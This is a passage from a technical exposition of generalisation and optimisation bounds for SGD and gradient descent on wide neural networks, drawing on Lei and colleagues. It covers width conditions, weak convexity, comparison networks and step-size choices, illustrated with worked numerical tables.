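| 10,000,000 | 0.003 | 1.4 |

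With smoothness alone and ρ = 1, the factor would be about 3 × 10^43 at every width.

The exponent stays bounded when m is at least of order (ηT)³, the same condition as in the travel bound and for the same reason. Halving η and doubling T therefore leaves the required width unchanged, but doubling the horizon ηT multiplies it by eight. The convex example with 10,000 training examples needed a horizon of about 58, which gives a width of about 58³ ≈ 195,000 units, ignoring constants.

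Richards and Rabbat introduced the idea of replacing smoothness with the most negative eigenvalue. They proved that, for GD, the exponent in the stability bound depends on step size times downward curvature, summed over the steps, where the curvature is measured only at the points GD visits. If the downward curvature is at most T^(−1/4), their theorem allows step sizes that shrink roughly like t^(−3/4) instead of 1/t. The number of steps can then grow in proportion to n, and the gap is of order T^(1/4)/n, as for a convex loss. However, they assumed that the loss has bounded gradients, an assumption that Richards and Kuzborskij did not need for the squared loss.

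The condition on m is sufficient, but it seems to require far more width than necessary. Richards and Kuzborskij trained sigmoid networks for 10,000 steps of size 1 on synthetic data, with ten-dimensional inputs and labels from a single sigmoid unit. The gradient was almost monotone, meaning that the inner product between a difference in weights and the matching difference in gradients, which is never negative for a convex loss, was at most slightly negative. For 10,000 steps, the cubic condition would require about 10^12 units, far more than any such experiment could use.

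The curvature bound is loose partly because it lets the residual grow with the distance travelled, whereas successful training shrinks it. Richards and Rabbat cite experiments in which the negative eigenvalues of the Hessian shrank during training. *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* (Taheri and Thrampoulidis, 2023) accounts for this effect in classifiers through "self-bounded" weak convexity, which limits the downward curvature to a constant times the training loss divided by √m. The problem therefore becomes closer to convex as the loss falls.

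The Hessian argument also needs an activation function with a second derivative, which ReLU lacks at zero. The stability result of Ma and colleagues for homogeneous networks does not depend on weak convexity, and it covers fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations. But it requires step sizes that shrink, though they can shrink as slowly as 1/√t.

### The stability theorem for SGD

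Lei and colleagues combine these bounds into a theorem about on-average model stability. Suppose that η ≤ 1/(2ρ) and that

m ≥ 128(1 + 2ηρ)²(ηT)³

Let W_t^(i) be the weights after t steps of SGD on the sample in which a fresh example replaces example i. Then for every t ≤ T − 1,

(1/n) Σ_i E‖W_{t+1} − W_{t+1}^(i)‖² ≤ (8e²ρ(1 + t/n)η²/n) × (E[L_S(W_0)] + … + E[L_S(W_t)])

This is Lei and Ying's bound for convex losses, with e² in place of e. For a wide enough network, the only effect of non-convexity on the bound is to multiply the squared distance by about 2.7.

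The proof tracks the squared distance between the runs at each step. When SGD draws a shared example, the width condition ensures that this squared distance grows by at most a factor of 1 + 1/t. Over t steps, these factors multiply to at most e.

When SGD draws the swapped example, the two runs follow unrelated gradients, and the inequality

(a + b)² ≤ (1 + p)a² + (1 + 1/p)b²

separates the old distance a from the new push b, for any p > 0. A small p protects the old distance but inflates the push. Lei and colleagues choose p = n/t. Since the swapped example comes up only once in n steps on average, the factor 1 + n/t raises the expected squared distance by a factor of just 1 + 1/t per step, which accumulates to another e. The push carries the factor 1 + t/n that appears in the theorem. Its size is η times the difference between two gradients. The loss on each example limits its gradient,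 and averaging over i turns those losses into the training loss.

The three parts of the bound can now be read separately:

- The factor η² reflects the length of the push. Halving the step size makes each push a quarter as large in squared distance.
- The factor 1/n is the probability of drawing the swapped example at a given step. The correction 1 + t/n is close to 1 for short runs. After many passes it is close to t/n, because repeated pushes from the same example can add up in the same direction.
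- The sum of training losses stays small if the network fits its data early, as in the convex case.

If the training loss stays near some level L̄, the sum is about tL̄. After one pass (t = n), the squared distance is at most about 16e²ρη²L̄. This bound does not depend on n, so more data does not improve it unless the steps also become smaller.

To get from stability to generalisation, Lei and colleagues use the lemma that includes the training loss. It gives

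E[L(W_t) − L_S(W_t)] ≤ (4e²ρ²(1 + t/n)η²/n) Σ_j E[L_S(W_j)] + 4eρη √((1 + t/n) E[L_S(W_t)] Σ_j E[L_S(W_j)] / n)

where both sums run from step 0 to step t. If the loss again stays near L̄, the right-hand side is a multiple of L̄. The table shows this multiple for n = 10,000, ρ = 2 and a horizon of 100.

| Step size η | Steps T | Passes | Bound on the gap, relative to the training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
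| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 10 | 24% |

All three runs can move the weights equally far, but with shorter steps the gap depends less on how often SGD happens to draw a particular example. Shortening the steps soon stops helping, because even arbitrarily small steps would leave the bound at 23%.

The width requirement is much harder to meet. For the one-pass run in the table, the theorem requires about 138 million hidden units, or about 81 million with the exact limits for the hyperbolic tangent instead of the rounded ones. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how η, T, n and m trade off, but not for choosing a width in practice.

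### Why gradient descent needs less width for the same gap

Richards and Kuzborskij had proved the corresponding result for GD, also with a width of order (ηT)³ for the generalisation gap. (Their complete risk bound needs order (ηT)⁵, because it must also control the training loss.) In the sharper constants of Lei and colleagues, the GD bound is

E[L(W_t) − L_S(W_t)] ≤ (4eηρ/n + 4e²η²ρ²t/n²) × (E[L_S(W_0)] + … + E[L_S(W_{t−1})])

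With the table's horizon and sample size, this is 23% of the training loss, the value that SGD approaches as its step size shrinks.

Every GD step uses the swapped example with weight 1/n, so a single step separates the two runs by a distance of order η/n, which is a squared distance of order η²/n². An SGD step uses the swapped example with probability 1/n. If it does, it separates the runs by a distance of order η, and otherwise it adds no separation, so the average squared distance is of order η²/n. Over t steps, the two stability bounds differ only in that GD has a factor of t + 1 where SGD has n + t.

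Lei and colleagues then weaken the width condition for the GD gap. The downward curvature that matters is the curvature on the line between the two runs. At either end of that line, the average residual over the run's own training set is no larger than the starting loss allows, because GD never raises the training loss. Between the ends, the residual can grow only with the distance between the runs. The downward curvature is therefore at most of order

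(1 + ‖W_t − W_t^(i)‖)/√m

and the distance from W_0 no longer appears.

Richards and Kuzborskij bounded the distance between the runs by adding the distance each had travelled from W_0, which is of order √(ηT). Their bound doesn't use the fact that the runs share all but one of their examples. Lei and colleagues prove, again by induction, that the runs stay within order (ηT)^(3/2)/n of each other. As long as the runs have stayed close, the curvature between them is small, so they remain close after the next step. For n = 10,000 and a horizon of 100, this bounds the distance by about 1.1, compared with 20 from adding the two travel bounds.

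With this estimate, the width condition for the GD gap falls from order (ηT)³ to order

(ηT)⁵/n² + (ηT)²

In the example, the two orders are 1,000,000 and 10,100. With constants included, the new condition requires about 715,000 units at η = 0.01, compared with 138 million for SGD. The improvement depends on the horizon ηT being short relative to the sample size n. The term (ηT)² dominates up to a horizon of about n^(2/3). At ηT = n, the new condition is of order n³, the same as the old one.

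The argument does not apply to SGD because each step depends on the loss on a single example. Even when the average training loss is low, the residual on the next example drawn may be larger than it was at the start, so the analysis has to use the distance from W_0 instead. The condition in the stability theorem is still of order (ηT)³ for SGD.

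## How low does the training loss get along the way?

The stability theorem bounds the generalisation gap by the training losses at every step of SGD, so it is useful only together with a bound on those losses. A standard way to bound them for convex problems is to track the distance between the current weights and those of a good network, and show that this distance shrinks whenever the training loss is high. A distance cannot fall below zero, so the loss cannot stay high for long. Lei and colleagues adapt this argument to wide networks, whose loss is only nearly convex. We keep the same simplifying assumptions about inputs, labels and activation function, so ρ is still about 2 and the initial loss is at most ½.

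### The comparison network

The good network is V from the decomposition of excess risk, the minimiser of L(W) + ‖W − W_0‖²/(ηT). Nobody computes V, which appears only in the proof. Let D be its distance from W_0. The argument would work for any fixed network, but the resulting bound on the training loss contains that network's risk and a multiple of its squared distance from W_0 divided by ηT. The proof uses V because it makes the sum of these two terms small.

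The best network W* may be a poor choice because it can lie further from W_0 than SGD could travel in T steps. V is always within reach. Its penalised risk is no higher than that of W_0, which is at most ½, so D²/(ηT) ≤ ½ and

D ≤ √(ηT/2)

For a horizon of 100, V lies at most 7.1 from the starting weights, while SGD can travel up to 14.1.

If the risk is quadratic, then along a direction with curvature λ, V covers a fraction λ/(λ + 2/(ηT)) of the distance from W_0 to the best coefficient. When the horizon ηT is 100, this fraction is 98% for λ = 1 and 33% for λ = 0.01. V therefore fits steep directions well and flat ones only partly, as gradient descent with early stopping does.

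For gradient descent (GD), Richards and Kuzborskij instead minimise the sum of the empirical risk and penalties on distance over all networks, so their comparison network can depend on the sample and may even fit every training label. If a network that fits every label lies close to W_0, this gives a smaller upper bound on the training loss than V does. V has the advantage of not depending on the sample. Its expected empirical risk is therefore L(V), so the bound can lead directly to a statement about population risk.

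### Following the distance to V

The proof starts from the same expansion as the travel bound, with V in place of W_0:

‖W_{t+1} − V‖² = ‖W_t − V‖² + 2η⟨∇ℓ(W_t), V − W_t⟩ + η²‖∇ℓ(W_t)‖²

We now average over the draw. Every training example is equally likely, so the average of ∇ℓ(W_t) is the gradient of the empirical risk. For a convex loss, the inner product would then be at most L_S(V) − L_S(W_t). A wide network's loss is only weakly convex, which adds κ‖W_t − V‖². Here κ = 2√(2ηT/m), because both W_t and V lie within √(2ηT) of the starting weights. The squared gradient is at most 2ρ times the loss, as before. Altogether,

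E‖W_{t+1} − V‖² ≤ E‖W_t − V‖² − 2ηE[L_S(W_t) − L_S(V)] + 2ρη²E[L_S(W_t)] + 2ηκE‖W_t − V‖²

The second term on the right pulls the weights towards V as long as their training loss is higher than V's. The last two terms, which come from the randomness of SGD and from non-convexity, can push the weights away.

Adding up these inequalities for t = 0, …, T − 1 cancels every intermediate distance, because each appears once on the left and once on the right. Only the first and last distances remain, and we can drop the last because it is not negative. Let L̄ be the average of the expected training losses at steps 0 to T − 1, and let Δ be the largest value of E‖W_t − V‖² during training. Dividing by 2ηT gives

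L̄ ≤ L(V) + D²/(2ηT) + ρηL̄ + κΔ

The average training loss exceeds the risk of V by at most the sum of three terms. This bound is a rearranged form of Lei and colleagues' theorem on the optimisation error of SGD.

- The distance term D²/(2ηT) is half of the allowance that the definition of optimisation error subtracts.
- The noise term ρηL̄ arises because each step follows the gradient on one example instead of the average gradient.
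- The width penalty κΔ accounts for downward curvature. If Δ stays fixed, making the network four times wider halves this penalty.

The noise term reflects a real effect of SGD. Suppose SGD estimates the mean of a set of training labels with variance 1, using the loss ½(w − y)². Each step moves w a fraction η of the way towards a randomly drawn label, so w keeps fluctuating around the mean, with a long-run variance of η/(2 − η). With η = 0.1, this raises the average training loss by 0.026, from 0.500 to 0.526. The noise term allows for an increase of 0.053, about twice as much.

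The noise term is proportional to the training loss, so we can move it to the left-hand side and divide by 1 − ρη, which is at least ½ for the permitted step sizes. The table shows the result for a network wide enough that the width penalty is negligible, with L(V) = 0.10, D = 2 and a horizon of 100.

| Step size η | Steps T | Distance term | Noise term | Bound on average training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
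| 0.25 | 400 | 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.150 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.122 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.120 |

V is the same in every row because it depends on η and T only through their product. Smaller steps remove the noise term but cannot reduce the distance term. If V had zero risk, the noise term would be small even for large steps, because the training loss multiplying it would be small.

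### How far the weights stray from V

The width penalty still contains Δ, the largest expected squared distance from V. The simplest bound on Δ adds the distance from W_t to the starting weights, which is at most √(2ηT), to the distance D from the starting weights to V. In the example the sum is about 16.1, so Δ is at most 260. For the run with η = 0.01, the stability theorem requires about 138 million units. At that width κ is 0.0024 and the width penalty is 0.63, which is more than the loss of the untrained network.

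Lei and colleagues obtain a much smaller Δ by using the pull towards V. The difficulty is that the pull depends on the training loss. SGD can fit accidents of the sample and push its training loss below that of V, and then the pull changes direction. They therefore split the difference in training loss into a difference in population risk and a generalisation gap:

E[L_S(V) − L_S(W_t)] = (L(V) − E[L(W_t)]) + E[L(W_t) − L_S(W_t)]

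The stability theorem already bounds the gap. The difference in population risk is at most zero if V predicts at least as well as the network at step t, so they assume

E[L(W_t)] ≥ L(V) for every t < T

This leaves the term from weak convexity, which adds at most 2ηTκΔ over the whole run. The width condition makes that no larger than Δ/2. Subtracting Δ/2 from both sides and doubling gives

Δ ≤ 2D² + 4ρη²C × (sum of the expected training losses)

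The factor C depends on the step size η and the number of passes. It is about 17 for one pass with η = 0.01, mostly because of the generalisation gap.

The sum of the losses is at most of order T, so the second term is at most of order η²T. If SGD makes a bounded number of passes with steps of order 1/√T or smaller, Δ is at most of order D² + 1. If D is also fixed, the weights stay within a fixed distance of V, even though the general bound on how far they travel grows with T.

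Δ and the training losses each appear in the other's bound. Both inequalities are linear, so we can solve them together. The table shows the result for the same example, with n = 10,000, one pass and η = 0.01.

| Width m | Width penalty, going through W_0 | Width penalty, using the pull towards V | Bound on average training loss, using the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 million | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
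| 10 billion | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.13 |

Lei and colleagues' general result bounds the average training loss by 4L(V) + 4D²/(ηT), under a further width condition that is also of order at most (ηT)³. The factor of 4 makes the bound too loose to predict an actual training loss, and in the example the bound exceeds the initial loss of 0.5. The factor matters little in the proof, which uses the bound only to control the noise, the gap and the distance from V. In each of these, the training loss is multiplied by a factor that shrinks with the step size, so the 4 does not multiply L(V) in the final excess risk bound.

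### If SGD already beats the comparison network

The assumption that no iterate predicts better than V looks odd, because it excludes a good outcome. Suppose it fails at some step s, so that E[L(W_s)] < L(V). Subtracting the lowest achievable risk from both sides gives

E[L(W_s)] − L(W*) < L(V) − L(W*)

The right-hand side is no larger than the approximation term in the excess risk decomposition. The network at step s therefore has an expected excess risk below a term that the final bound must include anyway. Lei and colleagues conclude that the assumption does not essentially affect their results.

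That is true if we only want to know whether SGD produces a good network at some point. But that guarantee is weaker, because it covers one unidentified step instead of the average over all steps. Finding that step would take held-out data. The assumption is unnecessary if the distance between W* and W_0 does not grow with n or T. The proof can then use W* in place of V, and no network of the same architecture has a lower population risk than W*.

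### From (ηT)⁵ to (ηT)³

The same distance explains why earlier theory needed far wider networks. Richards and Kuzborskij measured the downward curvature between W_t and the comparison network, which is proportional to the distance between them divided by √m. Multiplying this curvature by the squared distance gives a penalty of order

‖W_t − V‖³/√m

where V now stands for any comparison network. They bounded the distance by going through W_0. Since GD can travel a distance of order √(ηT), the cube contributes a term of order (ηT)^(3/2)/√m.

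For this term not to dominate, it should be no larger than the distance term, which is of order 1/(ηT) when the comparison network lies at a fixed distance from the start. This requires

(ηT)^(3/2)/√m ≤ 1/(ηT), or m ≥ (ηT)⁵

Lei and colleagues split the cube into two parts. For one factor of the distance they keep the crude estimate √(ηT), and for the other two they use the sharper bound on the expected squared distance. If that bound stays constant, the penalty is of order √(ηT)/√m, and the requirement becomes

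√(ηT)/√m ≤ 1/(ηT), or m ≥ (ηT)³

The improvement is large even for moderate horizons. Ignoring constants, the two requirements are:

| Horizon ηT | Width of order (ηT)³ | Width of order (ηT)⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 58 | 195,000 | 656 million |
| 100 | 1 million | 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 10^15 |

For GD, the expected squared distance to V stays constant if D does and the horizon is at most of order √n. SGD also needs a step size of order 1/√T or smaller. But a width of order (ηT)³ is enough even when V moves away from W_0 as the horizon grows. The condition in the stability theorem implies κ ≤ 1/(4ηT), so the 2D² in the bound on Δ adds at most D²/(2ηT) to the width penalty, which is no more than the distance term. The rest of Δ adds at most ρηCL̄, which has the same form as the noise term. At this width, non-convexity therefore increases only the constants in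 the training bound.

In this proof GD also needs a width of order (ηT)³ for its training loss, even though its generalisation gap needs less.

### Average, random and last iterates

GD never increases the training loss, so the bound on the average training loss also bounds the final one. The GD bound also has no noise term, because each step lowers the training loss by enough to offset the squared gradient in the expansion of the distance.

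The training loss of SGD may go up at any step, including the last. The inequality for the sum of the losses limits how often this can happen but not when, so it bounds only the average training loss over all iterates.

One can get a single network with the same guarantee by choosing a step number uniformly at random from 0 to T − 1 before training, and stopping there. The resulting network's expected risk equals the average in the theorem. Excess risk is never negative, so there is at most a 10% chance that this network's excess risk is more than ten times the average. The drawback is that training may stop very early, but the method requires no extra assumption.

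Averaging the weights themselves is more common in convex optimisation, where the loss of the average weights is at most the average of the losses. This inequality can fail for a neural network. Suppose a network has two hidden units with tanh activation, a single input x = 1 and both output weights equal to 1/√2. The hidden weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give the output 0.68, because swapping the units does not change the sum. Their average, (1, 1), gives 1.08. If the label is 0.68, the first two networks have zero loss, but the averaged one has a loss of 0.08.

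In a very wide network, weak convexity limits how much averaging the weights can raise the loss. The loss becomes convex if we add (κ/2)‖W‖², so the loss of the averaged weights exceeds the average loss by at most κ/2 times the mean squared distance of the iterates from their average. The average minimises this mean squared distance, whose expected value is therefore at most Δ. Averaging then adds at most κΔ/2 to the expected loss, which is half the width penalty already in the bound. The original guarantee holds for the averaged weights once this term is added. *Weakly Convex Regularisers for Inverse Problems* (2024) treats averaged iterates in a similar way, with extra terms that depend on squared distances.

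People usually keep the last iterate. Even for convex losses, theory has only recently come close to justifying this for SGD with a large constant step size. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, prove that for any constant step size η below 2/ρ, the expected excess loss of the last iterate after T steps is at most of order 1/(ηT) plus η times the mean squared gradient at the minimiser, up to logarithmic factors. If the minimiser fits every example, the second term is zero and the rate is nearly 1/T. The best earlier rate for general smooth convex losses at η = 1/ρ was 1/√T. However, the constants are large. With ρ = 1, η = 1, no noise and a minimiser at distance 1 from the starting point, the bound after 10,000 steps is about 112, while smoothness alone limits the initial excess loss to ½.

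Schliserman and Koren's proof compares SGD with a copy of itself that skips a block of steps and then uses the same examples. Because the loss is convex, these shared steps never push the two runs further apart. The copy behaves like an earlier iterate, so the proof can compare the last gradient with those 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps before it. For a neural network, a step can increase the distance between two runs by a factor of up to 1 + ηκ, so the proof does not apply directly.

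In *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different method to bound the last iterate, the network that training ends with. They compare a deep network trained by SGD with the linear model it approaches as its width m grows, trained by GD. After T steps, the expected squared difference between the two predictions is at most of order (ηT)⁵/m + η, with factors that depend on the depth and the input dimension. The η term again comes from gradient noise. The bound is informative only if m is well above (ηT)⁵.

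## Which step size and number of steps give the best bound?

Adding the bounds on the generalisation gap and the training loss gives a two-term bound on the excess risk. One term falls as the training horizon ηT grows, and the other rises with the step size η, so we can work out which η and T keep their sum small. We keep the simplifying assumptions about inputs, labels and activation function, and start with training that lasts at most one pass (T ≤ n).

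### Adding the gap to the training loss

Let L̄ again be the average of the expected training losses at steps 0 to T − 1. The stability theorem bounds the gap at each step. Averaging over the steps gives

average gap ≤ (8e²ρ²η² + 4√2·eρη) × L̄

The sample size n cancels because there are at most n steps, and each draws the swapped example with probability 1/n. Since ρη is at most ½, the right-hand side is at most 45ρηL̄.

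The bound on the training loss was

L̄ ≤ L(V) + D²/(2ηT) + ρηL̄ + κΔ

where V is the comparison network and D is its distance from the starting weights W_0. In a wide enough network, the width penalty κΔ adds at most another D²/(2ηT) and a multiple of ηL̄. Adding the average gap to the average training loss therefore gives

average population risk ≤ L(V) + D²/(ηT) + CηL̄

where C is a constant that does not depend on n, T or m.

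V minimises L(W) + ‖W − W_0‖²/(ηT), so the first two terms are the lowest possible value of this penalised risk. We write Λ for the amount by which that value exceeds the risk of the best network:

Λ(s) = min over W of {L(W) + s‖W − W_0‖²} − L(W*)

At s = 1/(ηT), this is the approximation term from the original decomposition of excess risk. The average training loss L̄ is at most 4L(V) + 4D²/(ηT), which equals 4L(W*) + 4Λ. After we substitute this, the product ηΛ appears, but it is no larger than a constant times Λ because η is at most 1/(2ρ). The result is the excess risk theorem of Lei and colleagues:

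(1/T) Σ_t E[L(W_t)] − L(W*) ≤ constant × [Λ(1/(ηT)) + ηL(W*)]

The theorem requires η ≤ 1/(2ρ), T at most of order n, and a width m of order (ηT)³. It still assumes that no iterate has a lower expected population risk than V.

The second term, ηL(W*), combines the gradient noise from the training bound with the sensitivity to individual examples from the stability bound.

### How fast the approximation term falls

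To choose η, we need to know how quickly Λ shrinks as the horizon grows. Lei and colleagues assume that there are constants c and α, with α between 0 and 1, such that

Λ(s) ≤ c·s^α for every s > 0

The regularity assumption comes from the theory of kernel methods, where the exponent α describes how regular the target function is. The exponent lies in (0, 1]. With s = 1/(ηT), the approximation term is at most of order (ηT)^(−α).

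If the best network lies at a fixed distance B from W_0, then Λ(s) ≤ sB² and α = 1.

A quadratic risk shows how a smaller α can arise. Along a direction with curvature λ and best coefficient b, the contribution to Λ(s) is

λsb²/(λ + 2s)

Each steep direction contributes about sb² to Λ(s), which is the penalty for moving to the best coefficient. Each flat direction contributes about λb²/2, because V hardly moves along it and leaves its signal unfitted. Suppose there are infinitely many directions k = 1, 2, 3, …, with curvature 1/k² and a best coefficient of 1 in each. The best coefficients lie infinitely far from the start, although the starting excess risk is only 0.82. Summing the contributions gives Λ(s) ≤ 1.11√s, so α = ½. The approximation term is about 0.11 at a horizon of 100 and 0.011 at a horizon of 10,000. If α were 1, the same hundredfold increase in the horizon would reduce the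 bound by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

The smaller exponent can give a tighter bound even when the best network lies at a finite distance. If we keep only the first 1,000 directions, that squared distance is 1,000 and α = 1 holds with c = 1,000. At a horizon of 100, this bounds Λ by 10, while the bound with α = ½ still holds and gives 0.11.

### Balancing the two terms

Without the constants, the excess risk bound is now

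(ηT)^(−α) + ηL(W*)

Suppose that L(W*) is positive and does not change with n. For a fixed number of steps, a larger η reduces the first term and increases the second. With L(W*) set to 1, the two are equal at

η = T^(−α/(1+α))

and each of them then has the value T^(−α/(1+α)). A larger step would raise the second term above this value, and a smaller step would raise the first above it. No step size can therefore make the sum less than half of what it is at the crossing point.

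The bound at the crossing point falls as T grows, so SGD should take as many steps as the theorem allows, which is of order n. (Whether many more passes help is a separate question, because the theorem does not cover them.) Lei and colleagues' recommendation for SGD is therefore:

- a number of steps T of order n
- a step size η of order n^(−α/(1+α))
- a horizon ηT of order n^(1/(1+α))
- a width m of order n^(3/(1+α))

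The average excess risk is then at most of order n^(−α/(1+α)). In one-pass training, the number of examples fixes the number of steps, so the step size alone controls how far the weights can move. It limits this distance much as the stopping time does in gradient descent (GD).

For α = 1, both the step size and the excess risk are of order 1/√n, as in Lei and Ying's result for convex losses. The non-convexity of a neural network does not worsen this rate, but it does require the network to be wide enough. Four times as many examples halve the bound, provided that the step size is also halved and the network is eight times wider. The whole pass then takes about 32 times as much arithmetic, because it computes four times as many gradients and each takes about eight times as much.

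If α is smaller, the bound falls more slowly and the network has to be wider. The required width rises from order n^1.5 at α = 1 towards order n³ as α approaches zero. This is because a less regular problem needs a longer horizon to make the approximation term small, and the width condition depends on the cube of the horizon.

### The recommendation for 10,000 examples

Let n = T = 10,000 and set every constant, including L(W*), to 1. For α = 1, the recommended step size is 0.01, the horizon is 100, the width is of order one million and the rate is 0.01. For α = ½, the step size is about 0.046, the horizon is 464, the width is of order 100 million and the rate is about 0.046.

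The next table shows how the bound for α = 1 changes if we choose other values. The width is the cube of the horizon.

| Step size η | Steps T | Approximation term | Noise term | Sum | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 1 billion |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 1,000 |
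| 0.032 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.063 | 32,000 |

The bound gets about five times worse if the step size is ten times too large or ten times too small. The larger step size also requires a network a thousand times wider, because the horizon is ten times longer.

Cutting training from 10,000 steps to 1,000 without changing the step size raises the bound from 0.020 to 0.110. The noise term does not depend on T, so it stays the same, but the weights have too few steps to get close to a good network. If we know in advance that there will be only 1,000 steps, a step size of 0.032 reduces the bound to 0.063.

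When α = ½, the effects of large and small steps are no longer symmetric, and a step size ten times too large increases the sum more than one ten times too small. The sum is 0.093 at the recommended step size, 0.15 at a tenth of it and 0.48 at ten times it. This is because the noise term grows in proportion to the step size, while the approximation term grows only with the square root of the factor by which the horizon shrinks.

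Nobody knows α for a real problem, so we may choose the step size for the wrong value. Using the step size for α = 1 when α is actually ½ raises the bound from 0.093 to 0.110. Using the step size for α = ½ when α is actually 1 raises it from 0.020 to 0.049 and requires a hundred times the width. In these examples it is safer to assume α = 1 and take the smaller step. In practice, one would try several step sizes and compare them on held-out examples.

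These numbers are orders of magnitude, not predictions. If we follow the constants through the proof for one pass with ρ = 2 and η = 0.01, the terms we abbreviated as CηL̄ come to about 0.7 times the average training loss, compared with 0.01 times if the constant were 1. This seventyfold increase lowers the best step size by a factor of about eight when α = 1, but it does not change how the step size should shrink as n grows.

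The constants in the width condition are also large. For this run, the full excess risk theorem requires about 253 million units, compared with one million when the constants are set to one.

### When the best network has no error

If L(W*) = 0, the noise term disappears and only (ηT)^(−α) remains, so the largest permitted step size and number of steps give the smallest bound. Lei and colleagues therefore take η constant and T of order n. The excess risk is then at most of order n^(−α), and the required width is of order n³.

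For α = 1 and 10,000 examples, the rate is 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The horizon is 10,000 and the width is of order 10^12. With ρ = 2, the step size cannot exceed ¼, so the horizon is at most 2,500. The full width condition then requires about 1.7 × 10^16 units, far more than one could train on 10,000 examples.

The rate improves gradually as the noise falls. For α = 1 and a known value of L(W*), the two terms are equal when

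η = 1/√(L(W*)·T)

and their sum is 2√(L(W*)/T). The table uses T = n = 10,000 and unit constants.

| Risk of the best network | Step size η | Horizon ηT | Sum of the two terms | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.02 | 10^6 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 10^9 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 10^12 |

In the last row, L(W*) is 1/n, and the bound is within a factor of two of its value without noise. Lei and Ying similarly observed that, for convex losses, the fast rate holds as long as the best risk is of order 1/n. For regression with noisy labels, L(W*) is at least half the noise variance. Keeping L(W*) at or below 1/n with 10,000 examples therefore requires a noise standard deviation of at most about 0.014, which is strict for labels between −1 and 1.

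The low-noise theorem requires a wider network, even though the problem is easier, because it guarantees a much smaller error. To bring the approximation term down to a target ε, SGD needs a horizon of ε^(−1/α), with or without noise. The width condition depends only on the horizon, so the width is of order ε^(−3/α) in both cases. Noise increases the number of examples needed. For α = 1 and ε = 0.01, both cases need a width of order one million, but the noisy case needs about 10,000 examples and the noise-free case only about 100.

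A limited width therefore limits how small the theorem's bound can be. With a width of one million and α = 1, the horizon cannot exceed 100 in these units. The bound for 10,000 noise-free examples is then 0.01, only a factor of two below the 0.02 for noisy ones.

### Gradient descent: the same rate for more computation

For GD, Lei and colleagues prove that the last iterate has an expected excess risk at most of order

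Λ(1/(ηT)) + (ηT/n)·L(W*)

as long as the horizon is at most of order n. The approximation term is the same as for SGD. The noise term depends only on the horizon because GD uses the exact gradient of the empirical risk, so short and long steps do equally well over the same horizon. What remains is the generalisation gap.

After one pass of SGD, T = n and ηT/n = η. The two bounds then coincide, which is why both algorithms have the same best horizon, n^(1/(1+α)), and the same rate, n^(−α/(1+α)). If SGD covers the same horizon in n/10 steps, each step must be ten times larger, and SGD's noise term is then ten times that of GD.

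GD needs more gradient evaluations than SGD. It can use a constant step size, so it reaches its horizon in about n^(1/(1+α)) steps. Each step needs the gradient on all n examples, which makes about n^((2+α)/(1+α)) gradient evaluations in total. SGD needs only n, which is fewer by a factor of about n^(1/(1+α)), the length of the horizon.

The table gives the results for n = 10,000 with unit constants.

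| Case | Algorithm | Rate | Step size η | Steps T | Width m | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | SGD | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10^6 | 10^4 |
| α = 1 | GD | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10^6 | 10^6 |
| α = ½ | SGD | 0.046 | 0.046 | 10,000 | 10^8 | 10^4 |
| α = ½ | GD | 0.046 | 1 | 464 | 10^8 | 4.6 × 10^6 |
| α = 1, no noise | SGD | 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 | 10^12 | 10^4 |
| α = 1, no noise | GD | 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 | 10^12 | 10^8 |

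SGD's advantage over GD is largest without noise. Both algorithms then take the same number of steps of the same size, but each GD step requires as much computation as 10,000 SGD steps. With noise and α = 1, the advantage is a factor of 100. It is somewhat larger with realistic constants, since for ρ = 2 GD's step size is at most ¼, so a horizon of 100 takes at least 400 steps.

The number of gradients measures total arithmetic, not training time. The 10,000 gradients in one GD step do not depend on each other, so parallel hardware can compute many of them at once. SGD must finish each step before starting the next. With enough parallel hardware, 100 steps of GD could take less time than 10,000 steps of SGD.

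Equal upper bounds do not imply equal performance either, as Wu and colleagues' example from linear regression showed.

Richards and Kuzborskij's earlier analysis gives the same rate for GD, but at the best horizon for α = 1 it requires a width of order n^2.5 instead of n^1.5. *Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* obtains the same GD risk bound with a width of order (ηT)³ and finds that smaller output weights reduce the required width further.

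Kernel methods provide some independent support for the recommended settings. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares deep ReLU networks with a kernel method. Its bound for SGD also contains a term proportional to η and another that falls as a power of ηT. In the case closest to α = 1, about n steps with a step size of order 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, give a rate of nearly 1/√n for the last iterate. GD needs about n^1.5 gradient evaluations for the same rate, as in Lei and colleagues' analysis. In Zhou and colleagues' work on smooth activations, η and T scale the same way in this case, and more regular problems allow faster rates.

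Explicit constants are a problem for this approach too. In that case, the corollary for deep ReLU networks requires at least about 10^11 training examples for 90% confidence.

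## What does each assumption buy, and what happens without it?

Each assumption in Lei and colleagues' theorems does a specific job in the proof, so we can work out what would fail without it.

| Assumption | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| Bounded activation φ | Limits the residual, and with it the smoothness constant ρ, at all weights |
| Bounded first derivative φ′ | Limits how fast the output changes as the weights move |
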